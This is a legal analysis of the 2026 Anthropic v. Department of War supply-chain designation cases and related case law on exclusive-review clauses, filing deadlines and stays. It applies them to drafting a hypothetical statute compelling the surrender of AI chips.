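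Under 41 U.S.C. 1327, a supplier has 60 days from notification to petition the D.C. Circuit for review of these actions, and no other court may review an "action taken under" section 4713. The supplier can still make the usual legal arguments. In its petition, Anthropic (2026) argued that the Pentagon had retaliated against it for its views, acted arbitrarily, skipped required procedures and exceeded its authority.

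Section 3252 doesn't specify a court for a suit like Anthropic's, so the company challenged that designation in San Francisco under the APA and the Constitution. It also challenged Trump's post and Hegseth's announcement there.

### The two timetables

The D.C. Circuit dates below come mainly from the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

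| Date in 2026 | Days after filing | D.C. Circuit (section 4713) | California district court (section 3252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 0 | Anthropic files its petition | Anthropic files its complaint |
| 26 March | 17 | | Judge grants a preliminary injunction |
| 8 April | 30 | Court denies a stay | |
| 19 May | 71 | Oral argument | |
| 24 June | 107 | Court adds a second petition to the case | |
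| 30 July | 143 | | Hearing on final judgment |
| 27 August | 171 | | Judgment mostly for Anthropic |
| 25 September | 200 | Court denies both petitions, 2–1 | |
| 13 October | 218 | Anthropic asks for a rehearing | |

The California court finished 29 days before the D.C. Circuit, although the D.C. Circuit had agreed to expedite its case and heard argument 72 days before the California judge held her final hearing. Two days after the argument, the D.C. Circuit judges asked for more briefs. On 3 June Hegseth refused to reconsider his determination, and by 18 June Anthropic had filed a second petition. The court combined the petitions and took further briefs until 3 August, over Judge Karen Henderson's objection to the extra round. It ruled 53 days after the last brief.

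One pair of cases cannot show that a single court is generally slower, especially since a second petition caused some of the delay. But the 200 days are close to the 213 that the same court took in the TikTok case, and the court had promised to move quickly in both. The 60-day filing deadline made no difference because Anthropic filed its petition five days after the Pentagon notified it.

The D.C. route should still end sooner, because the loser in California can first appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal court of appeals for the western states.

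On 6 March, before either court had ruled, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days at most, according to the news blog Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That period ended on 2 September, 23 days before the D.C. Circuit ruled, so a victory for Anthropic there would have come after the Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude. The draft chip treaty's 120 days, counted from 9 March, would have ended on 7 July, before either court had given judgment.

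### A determination or a procurement action

In April the D.C. Circuit was not sure it could hear the case. Section 1327 allows a petition against a covered procurement action, but Anthropic had challenged Hegseth's determination. The judges told both sides to brief whether the court had jurisdiction and whether the Pentagon had yet directed or taken any specific action against the company.

The doubt arose because, under the 2018 Act, the determination authorises a class of actions that the agency may then take as a separate step. If the determination was only a permission, Anthropic might have sued too early. It would have had to wait until the Pentagon excluded it from a particular contract, and perhaps file a new petition for each exclusion.

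The clause could also have left a gap in judicial review. It bars other courts from reviewing any "action taken under" section 4713, which could well include a determination, but its grant of jurisdiction to the D.C. Circuit mentions only covered procurement actions. If a judge had given both phrases the plausible reading least favorable to Anthropic, no court could have reviewed the determination until the Pentagon applied it to a contract.

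Anthropic could respond by citing the Pentagon's notice, in which the Department announced that it would take all the covered procurement actions, including excluding the company's current and future products from subcontracts.

In September the court denied both petitions on the merits instead of dismissing them. Since a federal court may not decide the merits without jurisdiction, it must have concluded that Anthropic had challenged something reviewable. In its opinion, the court treated the dispute as being over a decision "to exclude Claude" from the supply chain, not over a preliminary finding. By then the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and ordered staff to remove Claude. The outcome therefore gives weaker support to a company that sues over a determination before the agency has acted on it.

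A chip agency would probably work in steps as well. It might register a lab's servers as a covered cluster in March, order the lab to move them in April and name a collection date in May. If the review clause covered only "surrender orders", the lab would not know whether to sue over the registration. The TikTok Act avoided this problem by covering "any action, finding, or determination". But that wording could start a separate filing deadline at every step, and a lab that did not challenge its registration in time might lose the right to dispute its chip count. Congress could prevent this by starting the deadline at the order to move the servers and letting the lab challenge the earlier steps at the same time.

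### Why the D.C. Circuit refused a stay

On 11 March, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay. The court refused four weeks later in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In an unsigned statement, the judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and decided the request by comparing the harm on each side, without considering who was likely to win.

The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they considered it mostly financial. They thought even the hearing it wanted before the exclusion was valuable mainly for keeping its contracts. The company had not shown that the designation had deterred it from speaking. Amodei had said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers were unaffected, and there was some evidence that the refusal had attracted new ones. The judges counted the lost income as irreparable only because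 Anthropic could not recover it even if it won.

A stay would have required the military to keep using "an unwanted vendor" during an armed conflict. The court weighed this against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and ruled for the government.

This comparison would come out differently for many chip owners. Their case would be weaker than Anthropic's in one respect, because a judge might not treat financial losses as irreparable if the owner could recover them in the Court of Federal Claims. But a lab would be giving up servers it owned, while Anthropic was losing a customer. The government also could not argue that a stay in a chip case would force it to buy anything. It would have to argue that leaving the chips in place for a few more months was dangerous, which a judge might find hard to accept if the lab had only 20 chips.

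The government had also suggested that section 1327 takes away the D.C. Circuit's power to grant a stay. The judges left that question open in a footnote because they refused the stay anyway. The sponsors of a chip statute should specify in its text whether the reviewing court can grant stays.

The California judge, Rita Lin, had granted a preliminary injunction 13 days earlier. The two orders operated together for about five months. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported in April that under the two orders Anthropic could not take part in Pentagon contracts but could go on working with other agencies. It also reported that defence contractors could use Claude, except in their Pentagon work.

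### A hearing after the exclusion

The two courts also disagreed about when Anthropic should have had a hearing. Hegseth had relied on the urgency exception to exclude the company before it could respond. The Pentagon sent its supporting documents on 19 March. Anthropic replied, and Hegseth rejected the reply on 3 June, 91 days after the company received the original notice.

The D.C. Circuit found this adequate because the Pentagon needed to act quickly, and due process therefore allowed it to give notice and a chance to respond afterwards. Anthropic also argued that there had been no real urgency, so the 2018 Act required notice in advance. The court did not think this mattered because, even if the Pentagon had broken the Act, Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge" by the time of the ruling and could not show that an earlier one would have gone better.

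That last step is hard to accept because Hegseth was deciding whether to withdraw his own determination. His refusal in June is poor evidence of what he would have done in February with an open mind. If courts reasoned this way, an agency could fix almost any failure to hold a hearing by holding one later and rejecting the objections. Anthropic had also pointed out that the claim of urgency was undercut by the Pentagon's wanting it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

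Lin reached the opposite result on the section 3252 designation. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she held that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to a hearing first and that the government had not shown any urgency to justify skipping it. The Pentagon conceded procedural errors under section 3252, and she found they were not harmless.

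The government would cite the D.C. Circuit's holding to defend chip orders that took effect before a hearing. That argument would be most persuasive for orders the agency could reverse, just as the Pentagon can reverse a wrongful exclusion by signing a new contract with the supplier. The agency would struggle to argue that the lack of a hearing was harmless if it had already destroyed the chips.

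### What counts as a supply-chain risk

The 2018 Act defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it, so as to disrupt or deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that "manipulate" does not require a bad motive. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had sometimes stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Katsas accepted that the company meant well but thought the definition depended on its conduct.

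Henderson dissented. At oral argument she had spoken of a "spectacular overreach", according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. She thought the words around "manipulate" showed that Congress was concerned with deliberate, deceptive subversion. She considered Anthropic's open refusal of a contract term an ordinary commercial disagreement. She warned that the next AI supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk designation.

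*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, makes a similar complaint about the effect on contractors. Henderson's reading of the text is more convincing than the majority's. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts, and it is odd to say that a supplier is manipulating its own product when it has told the customer exactly what the product will not do. The majority's strongest reply was the practical point that a military that depends on a model needs to know the model will work, whatever the supplier's motives.

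The disagreement is relevant to chips because it concerned a statutory definition that only the D.C. Circuit could interpret below the Supreme Court. If two judges there read "covered chip cluster" broadly, their reading would bind every owner in the country. Under the ordinary rules, an owner could hope that another circuit would disagree and that the Supreme Court would resolve the conflict.

### Two explanations of the same events

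Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin found that it had violated the First Amendment by acting to make an example of a company that had criticised the government. She pointed out that days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which made little sense if he thought the company was a threat. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating afterwards. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but it held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

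The two rulings differ partly because the statutes differ. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that Anthropic fell outside the narrower definition in section 3252. But the First Amendment is the same under either statute, and the courts still reached opposite conclusions about whether Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon involved unconstitutional retaliation. When Congress names a single court to hear challenges, it usually does so partly to prevent such conflicts.

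The suits in San Francisco also made the government narrow its position. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* lists assurances that government lawyers gave early in the case, including that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. A government lawyer told Lin at the 30 July hearing that Hegseth's wider boycott was no longer part of the case, according to a running account by the legal website Lawfare, but Lin still ruled against the boycott.

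### Where the cases stood in late 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic accuses the majority of giving the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also relies on the decision's conflict with Lin's ruling. Former national security officials and Catholic theologians filed in support, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

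The court had not answered by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. If he is right, the full court will probably want new briefs and another argument, which would use up much of the time Congress saved by removing a layer of appeal. The exclusion remains in force in the meantime.

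In California, the government appealed the preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which opened the appeal on 2 April, according to Anthropic's D.C. Circuit brief of 22 April. Lin's final judgment has probably made that appeal pointless, since a preliminary injunction lasts only until the judge decides the case. There seems to be no public report of an appeal against the August judgment. The government normally has 60 days to appeal, so the deadline would have been 26 October.

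### Review clauses and orders under more than one law

As section 1327 required, only the D.C. Circuit ruled on the section 4713 designation, and it held that Lin's decision did not control the outcome there. But section 1327 did not cover a designation under section 3252, or a presidential order that cited neither statute. A Lawfare analysis concluded that Trump's order to every agency had no apparent statutory basis, and a clause limited to actions under a particular act will never cover such an order.

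A chip programme could easily run into the same problem. Suppose Congress passed a chip statute that gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive review, and the President, impatient with the statute's procedures, also ordered owners to hand over their chips under IEEPA, the emergency powers law behind the 2020 TikTok ban. Owners could challenge the IEEPA order in district courts, as TikTok did.

But the second statute also helped the Pentagon. Anthropic had to defeat both designations to recover its defence work, so its victory in California did not restore that work while the section 4713 exclusion still applied. It won relief only from the broader measures, which were the ban across other agencies and the boycott by contractors. Likewise, a cloud company that persuaded a district judge to block an emergency order would still have to obey an identical order under the chip statute. Relying on two laws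 would hurt the government most if the order under the second law went beyond the order under the first, such as by covering smaller clusters or making owners destroy chips that the statute only required them to move.

The government had an advantage in these cases that it would lack in defending an order to surrender servers. Even Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier, and the government took nothing that Anthropic owned. A surrender order would take property from its owner, so a district judge would have more reason to block it, and leaving a second route open for legal challenges would be more dangerous to the programme than it was to the Pentagon.

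Congress could close the route by basing the clause on what an order does instead of which law it cites. It could give the D.C. Circuit every challenge to a federal action that requires an owner to declare, move, hand over or destroy AI chips, "under this Act or any other law". Congress did something similar for the Alaska gas pipeline in 2009. For chips, wording that broad would also cover unrelated cases, such as customs officers seizing smuggled processors or police taking a server as evidence, so the statute would have to exempt them.

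## When courts have heard claims outside the assigned court

Even if a clause covered every federal order to surrender chips, some disputes would still go to courts other than the D.C. Circuit or be filed late. Judges have let people sue in another court, or sue late, on four main grounds. Some claims attacked a whole system instead of one decision. Some statutes did not clearly cover constitutional claims, and others did not mention defences in enforcement cases. Finally, some people had an excuse for missing the deadline, or the body Congress had chosen could not do its job. Careful drafting could close most of these routes, though closing some of them would raise constitutional problems.

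### Attacks on the whole system

In 1986 Congress offered legal status to some immigrants who had worked on American farms. If the immigration service refused an application, the applicant had to wait for a deportation order and could then contest the refusal in a court of appeals. The statute barred any other review of "a determination respecting an application". A group of rejected applicants and two organisations that helped refugees sued in a Florida district court anyway. They complained that officials interviewed people without competent interpreters, kept no transcripts and gave applicants no chance to answer the evidence against them.

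In *McNary v. Haitian Refugee Center* (1991), the Supreme Court voted seven to two to let the suit go ahead. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that "a determination" meant the refusal of one application, not the agency's way of handling all of them, and that Congress could have written a broader clause if it had wanted one. He added that a court of appeals reviewing a single refusal would have only a thin file, with no transcript, and could not judge from it how the programme worked. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, thought Congress had plainly left such complaints for the deportation case.

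Congress wrote a broader clause into immigration law in 1996. As Justice Clarence Thomas describes it in his concurrence in *Riley v. Bondi* (2025), courts may review "all questions of law and fact" arising from a deportation case only when they review the final order. A chip clause limited to "a determination that a cluster is covered" would repeat the mistake in the 1986 law. Several universities might accept the agency's counts of their own chips but object that it counts from purchase records without visiting anyone. A district judge could hear that complaint under *McNary*.

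The Court was stricter in *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994). A coal company did not want to admit union officials whom its employees had chosen to represent them. The Mine Act sent such disputes to a mine safety commission and then to a court of appeals, but the company went to a district court first. The justices held that it had to use the statutory route. They asked three questions, now known as the *Thunder Basin* factors, to decide whether Congress meant a claim to follow a special route:

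1. Would keeping the claim out of district court "foreclose all meaningful judicial review" of it?
2. Is the claim "wholly collateral" to the review provisions, meaning separate from the matters they cover?
3. Does the claim lie outside the agency's expertise?

If all three answers are yes, courts presume that Congress still allows the district court to hear the claim. The coal company's main argument concerned mining law, which the commission knew well. The company also objected that the agency could fine it before holding a hearing, but a court of appeals could decide that constitutional claim later.

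*Elgin v. Department of the Treasury* (2012) involved a federal employee whom the government had dismissed for failing to register for the military draft. He argued that the draft law was unconstitutional because it applied only to men. Federal employees must appeal dismissals to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that hears employment disputes, and then to the Federal Circuit. The Supreme Court held that he had to follow that route even if the Board could not strike down the draft law, because the Federal Circuit could.

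In *Axon Enterprise, Inc. v. FTC* (2023), by contrast, the Supreme Court let the challengers take their constitutional claims to a district court first. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had brought a case against Axon, a maker of police equipment, for buying its closest competitor. In a second case, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused an accountant, Michelle Cochran, of breaking auditing standards. Axon and Cochran both argued that the agencies' in-house judges were unconstitutional because the President could not easily remove them. Axon also argued that the FTC should not act as both prosecutor and judge. The statutes provided for review in a court of appeals, but only after the agency had finished its case.

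All nine justices agreed that the two could sue in district court right away. Justice Elena Kagan explained that appearing before an illegitimate decision-maker is a "here-and-now injury". A court of appeals could cancel the agency's final order, but it could not undo the hearing. She warned that the ruling was narrow and that the ordinary cost and disruption of agency proceedings would still not justify an early suit.

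### The *Thunder Basin* factors and a chip agency

Suppose Congress created a chip agency whose in-house judges decided how many chips an owner had. The losing side could then petition the D.C. Circuit. A cloud company facing a hearing over whether two buildings hold one cluster argues that these judges have too much protection from removal.

The company would have a strong case for going to district court. Its complaint is about the hearing itself, so review afterwards would come too late, as it would have for Axon. The complaint is collateral because it has nothing to do with network cables or chip counts. The agency presumably has expertise in hardware but not in the separation of powers.

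A university that objected to losing its servers before a hearing would have a weaker case for suing in another court. The coal company made a similar complaint in *Thunder Basin*, and the D.C. Circuit could remedy the university's by ordering the agency to hold a hearing or return the servers. Someone who argued that Congress had no power to require surrender would be in a similar position to Elgin, since the D.C. Circuit could strike down the order.

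The cloud company's advantage depends on having to wait for court review. If the statute let an owner petition the D.C. Circuit before any hearing began, as the AI Kill Switch Act would by omitting the agency stage, that court could decide the structural claim in time to help. The claim would still be collateral and outside the agency's expertise. But the Supreme Court has said that the factors can point in different directions and that the final question is what Congress intended. A judge would have much less reason to think Congress wanted a second route if early review were available.

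Congress can also remove the doubt by displacing the district courts "in so many words", as the Supreme Court recognised in *Axon*, but the SEC and FTC statutes had not done so. The D.C. Circuit relied on express wording of that kind when it turned away the Mountain Valley landowners in *Bohon*. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result in *Axon*, would have dropped the three questions. He complained of a "throw-it-in-a-blender approach to jurisdiction", as quoted in *High Court Says US Judges Can Hear Attacks On FTC SEC*, and thought the general statute that lets district courts hear federal questions already settled the matter.

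A chip statute could give the D.C. Circuit exclusive power over:

> any claim arising from this Act or from the way any agency carries it out, including a claim about a policy or practice and a claim that the Act or the agency is unconstitutional.

This wording covers both the broad attack in *McNary* and the structural one in *Axon*. The statute should also give owners the right to file structural claims before an agency hearing starts. *Axon* did not decide whether an explicit clause would hold if it also made the owner sit through an unconstitutional hearing first. Allowing early filing would make the statute safer because no court would have to decide that question.

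### Clauses that do not mention the Constitution

In 1982 the Central Intelligence Agency dismissed a technician, known in court as John Doe, after he told the agency that he was gay. The law allowed the agency's Director to dismiss anyone whenever he "shall deem such termination necessary or advisable" in the national interest. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that this wording ruled out a claim under the APA, because it gave judges no standard for reviewing the Director's decision. But the Court still allowed Doe to argue that the dismissal violated the Constitution.

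Rehnquist, writing for the majority, required Congress to be clear if it wanted to bar constitutional claims, since a law that left someone with no court to hear such a claim would raise a "serious constitutional question". This is the strictest form of the clear-statement rule, under which courts assume that review is available unless Congress has plainly ruled it out. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented because he thought that the Constitution does not promise a court for every constitutional complaint, and that Congress had left this decision to the Director alone.

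The D.C. Circuit applied the same rule to a forced sale in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, near a restricted Navy training area. In September 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them within 90 days, under the statute that President Trump later used to order the sale of TikTok. At the time, the statute provided that the President's actions and findings "shall not be subject to judicial review".

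Ralls sued in a district court. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit held that the bar on judicial review protected the President's decision that the purchase threatened national security, but did not clearly cover a complaint about the procedure that led to the decision. The court ruled that because Ralls owned the projects, due process entitled it to notice, the unclassified evidence against it and a chance to respond.

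Ralls won more than 21 months after the order, and the ruling did not cancel it. The company settled in 2015 and gave up the wind farms. The case shows that even a flat ban on review may not stop an owner from going to court to learn why the government wants its property. A chip agency could leave owners less to sue over by giving them the unclassified evidence with the order. The D.C. Circuit's Anthropic ruling suggests that the agency could supply the evidence later if the matter were urgent.

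*Elgin* is again the main authority on the other side. The plaintiff relied on *Webster* to argue that Congress had not clearly taken his constitutional claim away from the district courts. The Supreme Court answered that *Webster*'s strict rule applies only when a statute would leave someone with no court to hear the claim. Congress does not have to be as explicit when it only chooses which court will hear it.

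*Webster* therefore poses little danger to a provision that simply gives the D.C. Circuit exclusive review, but it could matter if the provision also limits which claims owners may bring. Suppose Congress let owners argue in the D.C. Circuit only that an order exceeded the agency's powers, and barred all other review without mentioning the Constitution. A lab with a due process claim could argue that Congress had not clearly barred the claim and, because the statute assigned it to no other court, file in a district court, as Ralls did. The Trans-Alaska pipeline statute avoided this problem by expressly allowing constitutional claims, with the same deadline as the other claims it allowed. In 2018 Congress amended the foreign-investment statute in a similar way. It kept the ban on review of the President's decisions but required any civil action challenging an action or finding under the statute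 to be brought in the D.C. Circuit.

### Enforcement cases under a silent statute

The Supreme Court's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp.* (2025), a case about junk faxes, largely determines whether an owner who never petitioned the assigned court can still argue in a penalty case that the agency misread the statute.

A federal law lets people who receive certain unsolicited fax advertisements sue for at least $500 per fax. McLaughlin, a chiropractic practice, sued the healthcare company McKesson on behalf of itself and other recipients. During the case, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled, at another company's request, that the law does not cover faxes received through online services. Under the Hobbs Act, the same statute that governed the nuclear storage dispute in Texas, the courts of appeals have "exclusive jurisdiction" to "determine the validity"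 of FCC orders. The district judge concluded that he had to follow the FCC's ruling, which left McLaughlin with $6,000 for 12 faxes.

The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Brett Kavanaugh sorted the statutes that allow early challenges into three groups by how they treat later enforcement cases, which he took to include private lawsuits like McLaughlin's.

| Provision on review in enforcement cases | Examples | Can a party dispute the agency's reading of the law there? |
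|---|---|---|
| Expressly bars it | Clean Air Act, Clean Water Act | No |
| Expressly allows or expects it | Toxic Substances Control Act | Yes |
| None | Hobbs Act, some securities and labour statutes | Yes, under *McLaughlin* |

For the silent statutes, he relied on a section of the APA that allows review in enforcement cases unless the law provides a "prior, adequate, and exclusive opportunity" for it. In his view, the Hobbs Act did not displace that rule, because to "determine the validity" of an order means to issue a formal judgment declaring it valid or invalid, whereas a judge in an enforcement case considers the order's validity only in deciding liability.

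McKesson relied on *Yakus*, the wartime price-control case. Kavanaugh answered that the 1942 Act contained a second sentence that denied other courts the power even to "consider" a regulation's validity. Congress left that sentence out of the Hobbs Act in 1950. He also noted that the need for quick and final rulings was greatest in wartime.

Kagan, dissenting with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, accused the majority of adding words to the statute and argued that the presumption in favour of review does not apply when Congress has provided a court. Her reading of the phrase is at least as natural as Kavanaugh's, since most people would say that a judge who refuses to follow an order because the order misreads the law has found it invalid. But drafters now have to work with the majority's reading.

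The ruling could badly weaken a chip statute that named the D.C. Circuit and did not mention enforcement cases. Kavanaugh pointed out that someone who sued early and lost may be unable to reopen the question, and that district judges must follow their own court of appeals. But the only district court under the D.C. Circuit is the one in Washington. If that circuit upheld the agency's definition of a cluster, a lab in Ohio that had taken no part in the case could still ask an Ohio judge to reject the definition. The Supreme Court was not troubled by such disagreements because it can resolve them itself, but doing so could take longer than the whole chip programme. The lab might also be able to argue that the rule was arbitrary. *McLaughlin* mentions that courts might review that objection too in enforcement cases, although the decision concerned only the meaning of a statute.

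The AI Kill Switch Act is one of the silent statutes, and the TikTok Act probably is too, but their large penalties would discourage many companies from taking the risk.

Congress can prevent these challenges with a provision like the one in the Clean Water Act, under which agency actions "shall not be subject to judicial review" in civil or criminal enforcement cases. But Kavanaugh warned in a footnote that such bars raise "significant questions" of due process, especially for people who did not exist, or had no good reason to sue, when the agency acted. He cited Justice Powell's opinion in *Adamo Wrecking*, in which Powell worried that small contractors might never hear of a rule. A chip statute could meet part of that concern by applying the bar only to people who had notice and a real chance to petition the assigned court.

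### Excuses for missing the deadline

Expressly barring owners from challenging an order as a defence to enforcement matters less if they can still petition the assigned court months late. Stuart Harrow, a Department of Defense employee, tried something similar. In 2013 he objected to six days of unpaid leave. His case was waiting before the Merit Systems Protection Board in early 2017 when the Board lost its quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act. The Board ruled against him in May 2022 and sent the decision to an email address he no longer used. He later found it on the Board's website and petitioned the Federal Circuit in September, after the 60-day deadline.

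The Federal Circuit thought it had no power to excuse Harrow's missed deadline, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Harrow v. Department of Defense* (2024). It held that a deadline is jurisdictional only if Congress clearly makes it so, and that the words "shall be filed" are not enough. Most filing deadlines are therefore claim-processing rules, which a court may be able to extend for good reason (equitable tolling).

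In *Riley v. Bondi*, the Supreme Court applied the same test in the case of a Jamaican man whom the government wanted to deport. Officials issued the deportation order in January 2021, but the dispute over whether he would face torture in Jamaica lasted until May 2022. He petitioned a court of appeals three days later. The justices held, five to four, that his 30 days to petition had started with the original order and had run out. But all nine agreed that the deadline was not jurisdictional. Since the government had chosen not to enforce it, Riley's case could continue.

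The Supreme Court noted that the deadline provision contained instructions for immigrants but none for courts, and that Congress had not placed it among the provisions on what courts may review. Congress does not need "magic words" to make a deadline limit courts' jurisdiction, but the signal must be "exceedingly strong". A chip statute that merely required owners to file within 60 days would almost certainly fail this test, while one providing that "no court has jurisdiction over a petition filed after 60 days" would probably pass.

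The government can waive a claim-processing deadline, as it did for Riley. The Second Circuit later accepted two more petitions filed well after the 30-day deadline because the government had waived it there too. If the deadline for challenging chip orders were also a claim-processing rule, an administration that had lost interest in the orders could let late suits proceed by not objecting to them. The court would have to dismiss those suits if the deadline were jurisdictional, even without an objection from the government.

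Tolling can help an owner even when the government objects, but courts often have not settled whether it is available. *Harrow* left the question to the Federal Circuit, which had still not answered it two years later. In May 2026 the Federal Circuit (2026) rejected a postal worker's late petition because he had not shown a good enough excuse, so it did not need to decide whether any excuse could succeed. Deportation cases face the same uncertainty, according to the American Immigration Council's *Supreme Court Decision Sparks Confusion, Creates New Hurdles for Federal Court Review*.

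The Supreme Court's April 2026 ruling in *Enbridge Energy v. Nessel* gives drafters a way to make the deadline strict without making it jurisdictional. Michigan's attorney general had sued in state court to shut down Enbridge's oil pipeline under the Straits of Mackinac. Enbridge had 30 days to move the case to federal court but took 887. The Court unanimously held that judges could not extend the deadline for reasons of fairness, even though everyone agreed it was not jurisdictional. Congress had written detailed exceptions for particular situations, such as suits against foreign states, which implied that it did not want judges to add others. The Court did not decide whether a party could still waive the deadline.

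A chip statute could borrow this structure. It could allow 60 days from the date an owner receives an order, a new 60 days for someone who acquires a cluster later, and a fixed extension for an owner who proves that the notice never arrived. Listing these exceptions would protect the people Powell worried about and make it hard for anyone else to claim tolling. Congress should also expressly rule out any other extension, because the Court has sometimes allowed tolling even where a statute contained an exception.

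A chip owner seeking money in the Court of Federal Claims could not ask for tolling after missing the six-year deadline to sue. In *John R. Sand & Gravel Co. v. United States* (2008), the Supreme Court treated that deadline as absolute because decisions more than a century old had done so.

### An assigned tribunal that cannot act

Harrow waited more than five years because the Board had no quorum. In *National Association of Immigration Judges v. Owen* (2025), the Fourth Circuit considered whether such problems could excuse employees from using the Board.

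Immigration judges work for the Justice Department. An October 2021 rule required them to get a supervisor's approval before speaking publicly about their work. Their association sued in a Virginia district court, arguing that the rule violated their freedom of speech. The judge dismissed the case because such complaints belong before the Board or the Special Counsel, an official who investigates them.

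On appeal, a three-judge panel agreed that the statute covered the claims. But President Trump had since removed the Special Counsel and two of the Board's members, and the Board again lacked a quorum. The panel reasoned that Congress had sent employees to the Board because it expected the Board to be independent and to function. If that was no longer true, Congress might not have wanted to keep employees out of district court. The panel sent the case back to the district judge to determine how well the system was working.

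Some lawyers had already made a version of this argument. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog based it on the first *Thunder Basin* question, reasoning that Congress, which rarely lets agencies escape review, could hardly have meant to let a president end review by disabling the Board.

The full Fourth Circuit voted nine to six in November 2025 not to rehear the case. In December the Supreme Court declined to suspend the ruling because the government had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm (Howe, 2025, *Supreme Court rebuffs Trump administration’s request in dispute over immigration judges*).

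The Supreme Court reversed the Fourth Circuit on procedural grounds on 26 May 2026, in an unsigned opinion in its *Order List* (2026). The association had argued only that the statute did not cover its particular claims, but the panel had decided a much broader question that neither side had raised. The Court did not rule on whether district courts may hear claims when the assigned tribunal no longer functions properly. Even so, Bloomberg Government, in *Justices Side With Trump in Immigration Judges Venue Fight* (2026), expected the decision to end the judges' attempt to litigate the speech rule in court.

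Thomas, joined by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, would have gone further and rejected the panel's theory. He quoted an older case: "Conditions may have changed, but the statute has not." In his view, only Congress can change the route, however badly the Board works. In *Bonus 230*, law professor Vladeck calls Barrett's decision to join Thomas "ominous" for similar disputes because hers is often the deciding vote.

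Thomas is probably right about the statute, since its meaning should not depend on who holds office that month. But his argument does not address the constitutional problem. If an employee has a constitutional claim and the only tribunal that may hear it cannot sit, the situation is close to the one that troubled the Court in *Webster*. An employee who raised that point directly, with evidence of a long delay, would have a better case than the one the Fourth Circuit made for the association.

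A chip statute would face this risk only if it placed an agency board between the owner and the court. Suppose a three-member board had to hear every dispute over chip counts, and the President removed two of its members. Owners would still have to hand over their servers on the due date, but the board could not issue the ruling they needed to petition the D.C. Circuit. A district judge might well feel pressure to step in. Congress could prevent this by treating a dispute as denied if the board had not decided it within, say, 20 days, so that the owner could petition at once.

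## Bans on temporary relief when property is to be destroyed

Even if a chip statute sent every challenge to a single court, that court could still suspend a chip order while it considered the case. A suspension of a few months might matter more than the final ruling, because the draft treaty allows only 120 days for consolidating the chips. Congress might therefore forbid every court to pause an order before final judgment, as it did for wartime price controls and the transfer of the railroads to Conrail. Courts would probably uphold such a ban for orders to monitor chips and perhaps for orders to move them, but there is a serious risk that they would strike it down for orders to destroy them.

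### The power to grant a stay

In October 1939 the FCC, without holding a hearing, allowed a radio station in Columbus, Ohio, to move to the frequency of a Cincinnati station and more than double its power. Scripps-Howard, which owned the Cincinnati station, appealed to the court now called the D.C. Circuit and asked it to suspend the permission. The court had granted such stays for years, but the FCC now argued that the court had no power to grant them. The part of the Communications Act that governed the appeal did not mention stays, though another part did. The judges split evenly and referred the question to the Supreme Court.

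In *Scripps-Howard Radio, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1942), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the FCC's argument. Justice Felix Frankfurter called the stay part of a court's "traditional equipment for the administration of justice" and reasoned that without it, judicial review would be "an idle ceremony" if the situation changed irreparably before the court could correct a mistake. Courts should therefore assume they keep this power unless Congress clearly removes it. The Court did not decide when Congress may do that. A chip statute that did not mention stays would leave the D.C. Circuit free to grant them.

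The modern test for a stay comes from *Nken v. Holder* (2009), in which the Supreme Court told judges to weigh much the same four factors as for a preliminary injunction. The two most important are a strong showing that the applicant is likely to win and irreparable harm without a stay. Judges then consider whether a stay would hurt the other side and what the public interest requires, which are a single question when the suit is against the government. According to a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), this is still the standard test, but the Supreme Court rarely explains its emergency rulings. That makes it hard to predict how the justices would apply the test to chips.

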